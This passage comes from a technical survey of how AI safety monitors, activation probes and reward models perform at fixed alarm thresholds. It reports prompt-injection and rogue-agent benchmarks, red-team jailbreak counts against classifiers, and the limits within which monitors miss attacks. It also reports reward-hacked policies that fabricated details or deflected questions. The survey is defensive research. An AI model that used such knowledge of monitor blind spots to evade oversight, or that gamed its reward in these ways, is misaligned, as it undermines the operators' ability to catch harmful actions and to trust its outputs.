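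A finer scale alone did not produce this advantage. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on safe-or-unsafe labels, it averaged 64.3 across the policies. Training on the same labels converted to numbers between 0 and 100 gave an average of 64.6, while training on severity scores from another language model, adjusted to agree with the original labels, gave 77.9.

This suggests treating two kinds of change separately. The monitor still has to predict the same event if only the seriousness of each type of error changes, so a good probability remains useful at the new threshold. But if the company changes its definition of harm, the monitor has to predict a different event, and there may be no threshold on the old score that works. Severity labels help somewhat when the definition changes. The mathematical results below cover only the first kind of change.

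### A training loss is a choice of thresholds

A proper scoring rule is a loss for probabilities that is lowest, on average, when the model predicts the true probability. Log loss and squared error (the Brier score) are both examples. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) shows that practically every such rule is a weighted sum of the losses from simple two-way decisions, one for each possible probability threshold.

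Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, writes this out in terms of regret. For a threshold *t*, let a false alarm cost *t* and a miss cost 1 − *t*. (At *t* = 0.01, these are the extra costs from the running example divided by 100.) Let η be the true probability of harm and *q* the prediction. As before, there is regret only if *t* lies between them, and it is then |*t* − η|. The excess loss from predicting *q* instead of η is then

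∫ |*t* − η| *w*(*t*) d*t*, taken over the thresholds between *q* and η

where *w*(*t*) is the weight on threshold *t*. Suppose the true probability is 0.02 and the monitor predicts 0.005. The regret is 0.014 at a threshold of 0.006, 0.01 at a threshold of 0.01, and zero at 0.03, where both values lead to the same decision. Plotted against the threshold, these regrets form a triangle whose base and height are both 0.015, so its area is half of 0.015². Giving every threshold a weight of 2 turns that area into exactly the squared error.

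Log loss weights each decision threshold *t* by 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)], which is about 101 at a threshold of 0.01 and 4 at a threshold of 0.5. It gives slightly more total weight to the range from 0.001 to 0.01 than to the range from 0.1 to 0.5. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, so it gives the lower range only about 1/44 as much total weight as the upper range. For a monitor that sends actions to review at a threshold of 0.01, log loss is the better default.

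Training for a single decision puts all the weight on one threshold, but a developer can instead spread it over a plausible range. Flores and colleagues found a simple way to score models over such a range: move every prediction and outcome outside the range to its nearest end, then calculate squared error with a small correction. If the thresholds of interest run from 0.005 to 0.05, predictions of 0.6 and 0.9 both count as 0.05, so the difference between them doesn't affect the score. Few researchers evaluate models with any threshold range in mind. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences. Accuracy is appropriate only when false positives and false negatives are equally bad.

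Sharma considers a developer who can list several plausible distributions of thresholds but cannot say how likely each is. The training loss has a fixed total weight to spread across thresholds, and every threshold must get some minimum. The best guarantee comes from weighting each threshold in proportion to the highest density any listed distribution gives it, and using the minimum wherever that weight would be too low. Suppose one user's thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and another's between 0.75 and 1. With a total weight of 2 and a minimum of 1, the best weights are 1.75 for the lower range, 3.5 for the upper range and 1 in the gap. Each user's average regret is then at most 8/7 of the excess training loss. With squared error, the bound is twice the excess loss.

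In Sharma's simulations, however, a better guarantee did not produce a better model. When a simple model had the wrong form for the data, the worst average regret was 0.0177 with log loss and about 0.0170 with each of three alternatives, including the optimised one. When the model had the right form, regret was more than 50 times lower with every loss, and lowest with log loss. These were small synthetic problems, but the results suggest that the choice of weights matters much less than whether the model can fit the data.

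Spreading the weight also weakens what a developer can promise at any one threshold. A small squared error guarantees only that the average regret at a given threshold is no larger than the predictions' root-mean-square error. If that error is 0.01, the limit on average regret is also 0.01, or one unit in the running example, which a company could meet by reviewing every action.

### A calibrated monitor that never sends anything to review

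Calibration looks like a more direct solution, because users who face different losses from errors can each set their own threshold on a calibrated score. According to Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, every user's average loss then matches what the scores imply, and no other rule based on the score alone would reduce it.

Some users don't need perfect calibration. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who gives a 0.4 probability of rain on days when the true frequency is 0.2, and 0.6 on days when it is 0.8. Both forecasts are off by 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not still loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change any decision. But someone who takes one whenever the probability is above 0.3 does lose, because the 0.4 forecast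 leads them to carry it on days when the true frequency is only 0.2.

Hu and Wu define calibration decision loss as the most any user could gain from recalibrating the scores, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. If the usual calibration error is *e*, this loss is between *e*² and 2*e*. With an error of 0.01, the worst-affected user could therefore lose as little as 0.0001 or as much as 0.02.

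Decision calibration is a weaker requirement that depends on the decisions people will make. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) uses a version in which predictions must be right on average within each group of cases that leads to the same decision. If a monitor sends 200 actions to review and their average score is 0.05, about ten should be harmful. Individual scores can be wrong as long as the errors cancel out within the group.

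Such a requirement can cover many decisions with only a slightly weaker guarantee. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm whose error bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding a few more thresholds barely raises it. The bound also shrinks with the square root of the number of cases in a group. If a company reviews 10,000 actions but suspends only 100 accounts, the guarantee is about ten times looser for suspensions, where mistakes may do the most damage.

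Isotonic regression is a practical way to make a monitor that already ranks cases well serve several thresholds. It fits a curve from scores to observed frequencies of harm, with the restriction that the curve never goes down. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a single fit does nearly as well at every threshold as the best order-preserving adjustment chosen for that threshold alone. The restriction is important because, when every score is different, each comes with only one outcome, and no finite sample can show whether adjusting each score separately would help.

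None of this helps with the constant monitor from earlier, which gives every action the base rate of 0.001. That monitor is perfectly calibrated, so its calibration decision loss is zero. It is also decision-calibrated, as Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*. But it never sends anything to review, so ten harmful actions in 10,000 cause a loss of 1,000 units.

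Now suppose all ten harmful actions use a certain command, which appears in 100 actions. Reviewing those 100 actions would take 100 units and catch all ten harmful ones. A calibration check cannot reveal the monitor's failure because it only compares the monitor with other rules that use the same score, and a constant score doesn't show which actions use the command.

### Adding a comparison set

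Omniprediction deals with this by comparing the monitor with rules that can use other information. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that does about as well, for every loss in a chosen class, as the best rule from a chosen comparison set. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, state the requirement for each loss as

expected loss from acting on the predictor ≤ expected loss from the best rule in the set + ε

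where ε is a small tolerance. "Acting on the predictor" means choosing whatever would be best if its probabilities were true. The best rule may be different for each loss, but the predictor has to stay the same. If the comparison set includes the rule "review any action that uses this command", the constant monitor fails, because it costs 0.1 units per action and the rule costs 0.01.

To achieve this, the monitor needs multiaccuracy as well as calibration. Multiaccuracy requires its errors to be uncorrelated with a set of tests built from the comparison rules and the losses. In the example, one test would pick out the 100 actions that use the command. Ten of them are harmful, so their average score would have to be about 0.1, and the monitor could no longer give them all 0.001. Okoroafor and colleagues also show that a condition weaker than full calibration is enough, namely that for every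 threshold, the errors balance out both among the scores above it and among the scores below it.

To see why these conditions suffice, suppose harm occurred with exactly the probabilities the monitor predicts. Acting on the monitor's predictions would then be the best possible policy. Multiaccuracy means that each comparison rule has about the same expected loss in this imagined world as in the real one, and calibration at the thresholds means that the same is true of acting on the monitor's predictions. So no comparison rule can do much better than the monitor in the real world.

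The requirement is harder to meet when the comparison set is broader. A mediocre monitor could pass if the set contained only a few keyword rules. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that with a very broad set, omniprediction becomes equivalent to estimating the true probability of harm, so learning becomes correspondingly slow. A company with four thresholds could sensibly include its existing filters and a specialised monitor trained for each decision. The developer could then check on held-out cases whether the shared score leads to much higher losses than the specialised one at any threshold.

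### The cost in data

For losses between 0 and 1, Okoroafor and colleagues show that omniprediction takes about *d*/ε² labelled examples, where ε is the error tolerance and *d* measures the complexity of the comparison rules combined with the losses. Training for a single loss takes nearly the same number, so serving many decisions requires little extra data. With a method from 2023, the number grew as 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the tolerance would have taken about a thousand times as much data, compared with four times now.

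The method that needs the least data is too slow for large comparison sets, and a faster version needs about 1/ε⁴ examples. Both also choose at random among many predictors, so the same action could get different scores at different times, which makes a monitor harder to audit. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) removes the randomness without needing much more data. It also shows that multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a list, takes about 1/ε³ examples. Developers who only need good decisions can therefore save data by aiming for omniprediction directly.

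For rare harms, even 1/ε² can be a large number of examples. Dividing the running example's losses by 100 puts them between 0 and 1, and the gap between the constant monitor and the command rule becomes 0.0009 per action. A tolerance larger than that would let the constant monitor pass. A tolerance of 0.0009 makes 1/ε² about 1.2 million, before multiplying by *d*. This is a worst-case figure, and 10,000 labelled actions, ten of them harmful, would already make the command rule look good. But a developer with a few thousand examples cannot rely on the general theorem to rule out a useless monitor.

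These figures are for yes-or-no outcomes. For predictions with many parts, such as a world model's, Lu and colleagues prove general bounds that grow exponentially with the number of parts. Tang and colleagues avoid a similar problem for decision calibration by assuming that people become gradually more likely to choose an option as its predicted advantage grows. A fixed alarm threshold doesn't meet this assumption because it switches from no alarm to alarm at a single point.

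### Where the guarantee stops

*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an omnipredictor's scores may be wrong even on average. Suppose half of all actions are harmful, in a pattern that no comparison rule can detect. A monitor that gives every action 0.5 does about as well as any of those rules. If it instead gives every harmful action 1 and every harmless one 0.5, no decision gets worse, so the monitor is still an omnipredictor, but its average score is 0.75 when the true rate is 0.5. Anyone who copies these scores into an incident report as probabilities will overstate the risk. Developers whose users read the scores should also test for calibration.

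The guarantee is also an average over all actions, so it allows large errors on rare ones. If an attack occurs once in a million actions and losses range from 0 to 1, missing it every time adds at most 0.000001 to the average loss. Adding a rule for that attack to the comparison set does not help unless the tolerance is below that amount. Assigning a larger loss to missing the attack would help, but it widens the range of losses, so reaching the same absolute precision takes more data.

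Finally, these results assume that the monitor evaluates actions from the same distribution as its training data. A new threshold can violate this assumption only indirectly, by changing what the agent does. A blocked agent tries something else, as Claude Code usually does, so a stricter threshold changes which actions the monitor evaluates next. Okoroafor and colleagues have an online version of their method that tolerates even deliberately chosen inputs, but it needs the true outcome after every prediction, and a company that allows an action often never finds out whether it was harmful.

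## Monitors: accuracy at the alarm threshold

The guarantees in the previous section cover a range of thresholds, but a monitor in use raises its alarm at one threshold at a time. How high that threshold must be depends largely on how many alarms people can handle, which is very few in a busy system. Yet researchers commonly compare monitors using a measure that does not depend on the threshold.

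### What AUROC averages over

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random harmful case gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve shows how the detection rate (the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm) rises with the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold or depend on how common harmful cases are in the test.

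Two monitors with the same AUROC can detect very different shares of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose monitor A scores every attack above 95% of harmless cases and below the other 5%. Monitor B scores 90% of attacks above every harmless case and ranks the other 10% at random among the harmless cases. Both have an AUROC of 0.95 (for B, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5). If at most 1% of harmless cases may trigger an alarm, A detects no attacks and B detects about 90% of them.

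Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove an identity that accounts for this. Suppose reviewers look at a share *m* of all cases, starting with the most suspicious, and *R*(*m*) is the share of harmful cases they catch. If a share π of all cases is harmful, then

average of *R*(*m*) over every *m* from 0 to 1 = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

To see why, suppose a tenth of all cases rank above a particular harmful case. Reviewers catch it at any budget over 10%, which is 90% of the possible budgets, and it also outranks 90% of cases. On average, a harmful case outranks a share of the harmless cases equal to the AUROC, and half of the other harmful cases.

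When harm is rare (π is close to zero), AUROC is approximately the detection rate averaged over every review budget from 0 to 100% of cases. Budgets between 80% and 81% count as much as budgets between 0 and 1%. A company that can review only one case in a hundred will only ever use the 0 to 1% range, which makes up a hundredth of the average.

Gulati and Wunder had language models check their own answers to maths problems. They ranked the answers either by the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct, or by a probe on the model's internal activity during the same check. For Qwen2.5 on a set of school-level problems, comparing AUROCs did not establish a difference between the two rankings. But when reviewers could look at only 5% of answers, the probe's ranking exposed 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. The probe did better at that limit in all six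 combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 22.5 points.

*PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks alignment researchers to report detection at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% instead, and to plot the curve on logarithmic axes so the low end is visible.

### Why alarms have to be rare

Suppose an AI system takes a million actions a day and its operator employs enough people to review a thousand of them. If a monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, false alarms alone would take up all of the reviewers' time. At 5%, the monitor would send them 50,000 actions a day.

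The running example gave each review a fixed cost of 1, which assumes that another reviewer is always available. When reviewers are limited, reviewing one action means leaving another unreviewed, and the operator has to raise the threshold until there are few enough alarms to review. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) therefore use review capacity to limit the false-positive rate, which they cap at 10%, and look for the highest detection rate within that limit. They note that earlier work on AI control (containing systems that may be working against their operators) allowed people to audit only 2% of an agent's runs.

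False alarms also outnumber real ones when harm is rare. On *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go rogue, a language model acting as judge detected 95.4% of rogue cases with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. Rogue cases made up 8.1% of the test, so about 60% of the judge's alarms were real. If one case in a thousand were rogue, fewer than 2% of the same judge's alarms would be real. A monitor based on fixed patterns detected 86% of rogue cases but also flagged 78% of harmless ones.

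Some monitors have no usable setting within a small false-positive budget. Pramod and colleagues had language models score each step of an agent's run from 1 to 10, and raised an alarm when any step reached the threshold. If a monitor gives the top score to a step in 30% of harmless runs, even the strictest threshold will flag those runs. In their test on prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads, the lowest false-positive rate one monitor could reach was 63%, and another's was 86%. The first monitor did well at recognising harmful tasks split into innocent-looking requests, with an AUROC of 0.96 and 95.6% detection within the 10% budget.

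The cause was probably that the researchers had told the monitors to rate the content of the conversation. In the injection test, even harmless runs contained the planted instructions, which the agent ignored, so every run included alarming content. When the researchers told the first monitor to rate the agent's current action instead, it detected 99.7% of the attacks within budget.

An alarm can also come at the wrong time. For the split-up tasks, Pramod and colleagues marked the period from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the goal. Even the best monitor raised its first alarm during that period in only half of the harmful runs, mostly because it had already raised one over a preparatory step. AUROC counts an early alarm as a success, but an operator who acts on it interrupts the agent before it has done anything wrong.

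### Gao's audit

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), Gao tested how well monitors with a good AUROC perform at a fixed alarm threshold. There were four prediction tasks. One was recognising messages about high-stakes matters, and another was predicting, before a small Llama model had written a word, whether it would refuse a request. The other two involved agents. On AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, the monitor had to predict whether an agent that had just read a planted instruction would carry it out. On ST-WebAgentBench, it had to predict whether a web agent would fail its task.

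For each task, Gao built a monitor that used only the text, a probe on the model's internal activity, and a joint monitor that combined the two. Gao set the thresholds using a separate set of harmless cases that were not used in training. Gao took the highest score within each case, ranked the cases by that score, and chose the lowest threshold that would, with 95% confidence, keep the false-positive rate at or below 5% or 10%. Gao then fixed the thresholds and ran each monitor on its test cases once. The table gives the results for the joint monitors.

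| Task | AUROC | Detected, 5% budget | Actual false positives | Detected, 10% budget | Actual false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

Gao set a target in advance of 80% detection at both budgets, and no monitor met it. The shortfall had a different cause in each task. For high-stakes messages, Gao had only 69 harmless cases for setting the threshold. To be confident that false alarms would stay under 5%, Gao had to set it at the highest of the 69 scores, and the monitor used only about a seventh of its budget. More harmless cases would probably have allowed a lower threshold and more detections. For refusals, Gao had 372 such cases, and removing the safety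 margin would have raised the probe's detection at the 5% budget only from 71.9% to 74.8%. In that task, the two kinds of case overlap at high scores, so the remedy is a better monitor.

A second probe on AgentDojo averaged the model's activity over the whole request. It had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction, so its true detection rate at that budget is very likely below 10%. The two results are not fully comparable, because the AUROC compares single attempts, while each of the 38 cases consists of up to ten attempts, and the threshold had to exceed the highest score from a whole set of harmless attempts. But the main probe, measured by case throughout, had an AUROC of 0.803 and detected only two of the 38.

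Two monitors also exceeded the 10% false-alarm limit on AgentDojo, where the main probe raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases and the joint monitor in 20%. If the test cases had resembled the ones used to set the threshold, the probe would have had less than a 0.2% chance of exceeding the limit by that much. At the 5% setting, the text monitor stayed within the limit overall, with a false-positive rate of 2.7%, but its false alarms all came from tasks in the messaging tool Slack, where the rate was 14.3%.

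Probes can still be useful. Adding the probe to the text monitor for high-stakes messages raised AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but it raised detection at the 5% budget from 37.8% to 64.2%, so anyone comparing AUROCs alone would have underrated the probe.

### From steps to tasks

Researchers usually test a monitor on rows of data, such as single messages or actions, while the operator pays for false alarms by the task. One false alarm is enough to interrupt a task, however many steps went well. If each of *n* harmless steps has a chance *p* of raising a false alarm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one is

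1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If steps were independent, a false alarm rate of 5% per step would give a rate per task of 23% for five steps, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Real steps seldom are. If a monitor misreads the whole task in the same way at every step, the rate per task stays at 5%, and if no task ever gets more than one false alarm, the rate for ten steps is 50%. As Gao points out, an operator cannot work out from the rate per step where between those limits the rate per task will fall, and more test data of the same kind won't help, so the operator has to count alarms by task.

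The formula can also be solved for the false-alarm rate a monitor must meet at each step. If errors are independent, keeping false alarms to 5% of tasks requires a rate of about 0.5% per step for ten-step tasks and about 0.026% for 200-step tasks. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% per action for Claude Code's auto mode. On the same assumption, a third of sessions with 100 checked actions would have at least one false block.

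Detection also falls, because the operator has to raise the threshold to compensate. Gao recalculated the AgentDojo results for different numbers of attempts, setting a new threshold each time. At the 5% budget, the text monitor detected 36% of the attacks when a case was a single attempt, 19% with three attempts, 9% with five and 5% with ten. The first figure is based on only 14 attacks, but a decline is what the formula would predict.

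### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

The ST-WebAgentBench monitor had no threshold because Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases to set one with. The minimum follows from a short argument. Suppose the operator wants a false-positive rate of at most α. The most cautious threshold the data can offer is the highest score among *m* harmless cases. That threshold is too low only if all *m* cases happen to miss the top-scoring share α of harmless cases, which has a probability of (1 − α)^*m*. To be 95% confident, the operator needs this to be at most 0.05, so

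*m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

For a budget of 5%, this is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so the operator needs 59 cases. The table gives the minimum for other budgets.

| False-positive budget | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the minimum number of cases is 3 divided by the budget. The cases must be independent tasks, so a hundred steps from one session count as one case, and they must come from the same kind of traffic the monitor will run on.

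These minimums are enough to set a threshold, but one that leaves much of the allowed false-alarm rate unused. A threshold at the highest of 59 harmless scores flags, on average, one new harmless case in 60, or 1.7%, when the limit is 5%. With 372 cases, as in the refusal task, Gao could set the threshold at the twelfth-highest score, for an expected rate of 3.2%. Harmless cases are plentiful wherever a system is already in use. Evidence about detection is harder to get because, by the same arithmetic, a monitor has to catch 59 out of 59 attacks of a given kind before anyone can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of attacks of that kind.

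When there are too few cases, Gao's procedure sets no threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Reporting this as a false-positive rate of zero would be misleading.

### Two-stage monitoring

It is hard to get a low false-positive rate from a monitor that uses little compute, and running an accurate monitor on everything takes a lot of compute. Many developers therefore put a monitor that uses little compute in front of one that uses more, as Anthropic does in Claude Code's auto mode. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a first layer that used little compute rejected the great majority of negative examples.

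The two stages need to be accurate at different probabilities of harm. A false alarm from the first stage only triggers a run of the second model, so the first stage can raise many of them. Suppose that, in the running example, a run of the second model costs a thousandth as much as a human review and the second model makes no mistakes. The first stage should then pass on anything with a probability of harm above about 0.00001, a thousandth of the threshold for human review. The first stage hardly needs to distinguish a probability of 0.2 from one of 0.9, because it passes on both. But the second model never runs on the cases the first stage misses, so the pair can never detect more than the first stage does alone, as *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) observes of software that looks for security holes.

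*Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example from automated security testing, where 5% of candidate findings are real. The first stage detects 90% of the real findings with a false-positive rate of 30%, and the second detects 85% of the real findings that reach it with a false-positive rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply, giving 76.5% detection and 3% false positives. The share of alarms that are real rises from 14% to 57%, and people review about 7% of all findings instead of 33%. But if the second stage repeats the first one's mistakes, it removes no false alarms. A second prompt to the same model may therefore add little, so the second stage should use a different model or different evidence.

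Probes suit the first stage because they reuse calculations that the monitored model has already done. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, and estimated that the probes needed about a millionth of the computation of language-model monitors of similar quality. The average AUROC was above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm affects a user. The probes did much better at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, which a first stage can tolerate.

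Their own two-stage system instead sent the second model the cases whose scores were nearest the middle of the ranking, treating them as the least certain, and averaged the two models' scores. It typically matched the more expensive monitor at a half to a third of the cost, but could not improve on the best monitor. There are two reasons to be careful with that result. The researchers measured performance by average AUROC, which is a poor guide to performance at low false-positive rates. Also, half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the boundary between high-stakes and other cases fell near the middle of the ranking. In real traffic, where dangerous cases are rare, the middle of the ranking is full of ordinary conversations, and a developer would have to look for uncertain cases much nearer the top.

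Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons instead uses a threshold to decide what to escalate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system developed. The previous generation used one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's answers. The researchers replaced both with a single classifier that reads each answer in the context of the conversation, which was harder to defeat but took 50% more computing power. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and finally replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

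The table compares the four versions. A "serious weakness" here means a prompting strategy that people hired to attack the system used to get harmful detail on more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
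| Two classifiers in sequence | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic ran the final version on a month of real traffic without acting on its results. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges. The refusal rate of 0.05% includes any requests that deserved refusal, so the false-positive rate can be no higher. The second stage combines the probe's score with the classifier's, giving them nearly equal weight. This helps because the probe shares fewer errors with the classifier than a second language model does.

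The savings in computing power are well established, but not all of them come from having two stages. The third system used less than a fifth as much computing power as the second, but newer models and faster software alone accounted for a threefold reduction. Its first stage still used 77% of the computing power, so replacing that stage with a probe that needs almost none saved much more.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. Attackers found one weakness in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or two if the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the one before it. So the figures support the claim that the cheaper final system is about as hard to defeat as its predecessor, but not that it is harder. In 1,736 hours, nobody found a single strategy that worked on all eight questions. Experts working outside the paid programme eventually found such strategies for the earlier two-stage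 system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

A probe can also do well alone, given enough training data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, on over a million labelled passages from agents' sessions. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. The probe then detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3, prompted to do the same job, detected 72.7%. The probe reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% when it ran on a separate graphics processor.

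The size of that advantage depends on what the alarm is for. The probe detected 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%, so an operator who only wants to know which sessions to stop gains little from the probe's accuracy. The probe is better at finding the harmful passages within a session, which matters if the operator wants to redirect the agent and let the session continue. At a stricter 1% budget, the probe was also well ahead on sessions, detecting 80.2% against Kimi K3's 64.9%, but its detection of harmful passages fell to 65.0%. The comparison favours the probe because Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model, whereas Anthropic trained its second-stage classifier for the task.

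Alfano and colleagues found another case in which the monitor with the highest AUROC was the wrong choice. Their probe had the highest AUROC of the monitors tested, 0.962, on a set of isolated cybersecurity requests, which differed from the long sessions used in training. But all three language models did better than the probe at false positive rates below 10%.

The false-positive rate varied widely with the traffic. The threshold that flagged about 5% of the harmless test sessions, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult, flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. When the researchers replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam, the probe cut the share of all attempts that succeeded undetected from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, those attackers had not known about the probe, and it still missed at least one successful attack in 16 of the 88 kinds of misuse tested.

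Alfano and colleagues still used the expensive model, but they used it beforehand, calling it many times per passage to label the training data. Anthropic's second stage instead checks each flagged exchange as it happens. Labelling in advance is cheaper to run, but it provides no second check when a new kind of case appears.

### Training for the alarm

If only one part of the curve matters, a developer might train for that part directly. Gao tried this on the refusal task by training a probe to maximise only the area under the curve where the false-positive rate is below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, so a developer choosing by AUROC would have rejected this probe, even though it raised detection at the 10% budget from 77.8% to 81.1% and lowered actual false positives from 8.7% to 6.7%.

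This is a clear counterexample, but it is weak evidence for the training method. Gao had already seen the test results when trying the method, and a version aimed at the 5% budget lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. This may be because a narrower target leaves fewer harmless cases to train on, which is the weakness of decision-aware training described earlier.

Anthropic's probe uses a less drastic method. It scores an answer after every token (a word or part of one), and a single high score blocks the rest of the answer, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Ordinary training would push the probe to give every token of a harmful exchange a high score, even in an opening that could equally have led somewhere harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token's error by how high the probe had scored it. The probe then needs to give a high score only somewhere in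 a harmful exchange, while a single high score in a harmless one brings a heavy penalty, just as it would wrongly block the rest of the answer in use. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that an isolated spike would not trigger an alarm. At a fixed refusal rate of 0.1%, each change reduced the share of successful attacks in recorded data, and the two together reduced it most.

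The choice of labels can have the same effect as a choice of loss. Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of otherwise identical probes, one with a label for each passage and one with a single label for the whole session. They scored the probes on the part of the curve below 10% false positives, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At finding harmful requests, the probes with passage labels scored about 0.9 and those with session labels between 0.60 and 0.65. At picking out harmful sessions, the probes with session labels did better, but only by 0.01 to 0.02. A developer who needs one monitor for both tasks would therefore lose very little by labelling passages.

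## Reward models: accuracy where training pushes the policy

A monitor's errors matter only when the actions it misjudges occur. Training against a reward model makes an answer more common if it scores above the policy's other answers, even if the score is wrong, so overrating a rare answer can make it the policy's usual behaviour. Attackers also look for errors in monitors, but training exploits a reward model's errors without anyone intending it to.

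### How training amplifies an error

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the policy's starting behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best balance of score and penalty is a policy that gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(score/β)

A smaller β means heavier training. The table applies this formula to an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), with illustrative scores. The policy can give three answers to a question, and the reward model overrates the worst one.

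| Answer | True quality | Score | Share at start | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.54 | 49% | 78% | 14% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.36 | 49% | 13% | 0% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% | 9% | 86% |

This reward model correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers from the starting policy, because C hardly ever appears. Light training raises the average true quality from 0.74 to 0.82, but heavy training lowers it to 0.47. The average score rises throughout, from 0.45 to 0.53 to 0.63. When the score keeps rising after the quality has started to fall, the pattern is called reward over-optimisation.

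Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied reward model overoptimization in 2023, using a stronger reward model as the standard of quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that overoptimization occurs both in training and when a developer picks the highest-scoring of several answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies until training collapsed.

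Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that 41% to 66% of the rise in score during training did not reflect better quality. Their reward models had matching accuracy, and none checked facts. One gave high scores to confident specifics, and another to displays of diligence. Depending on the reward model, the trained policies either made up details about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of tests or deflected factual questions in 67% to 98%. A developer who knew only the accuracy figures could not have predicted which problem would occur.

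Average figures can also hide this problem in robotics. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot's success rate rose during training, but one kind of failure also became more frequent, and the reward model's errors were hard to see in the cases that training made more common. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that a reward model must be reliable on the outputs that training will reach, which its accuracy on existing comparisons does not establish.

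### Which part of the ranking matters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Chasing the Tail* which reward model errors do the most damage. They measure an answer's true quality by its rank among the starting policy's answers, so quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. An answer with quality 0.9 beats 90% of the starting answers, so a policy's average quality is its win rate against the starting policy. They allow the reward model to reorder this ranking in any way, as long as its scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1.

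Write *g*(*u*) for the true quality of the answers that the reward model scores *u*. After training, the win rate is

∫ *g*(*u*) e^(*u*/β) d*u* ÷ ∫ e^(*u*/β) d*u*, both taken from 0 to 1

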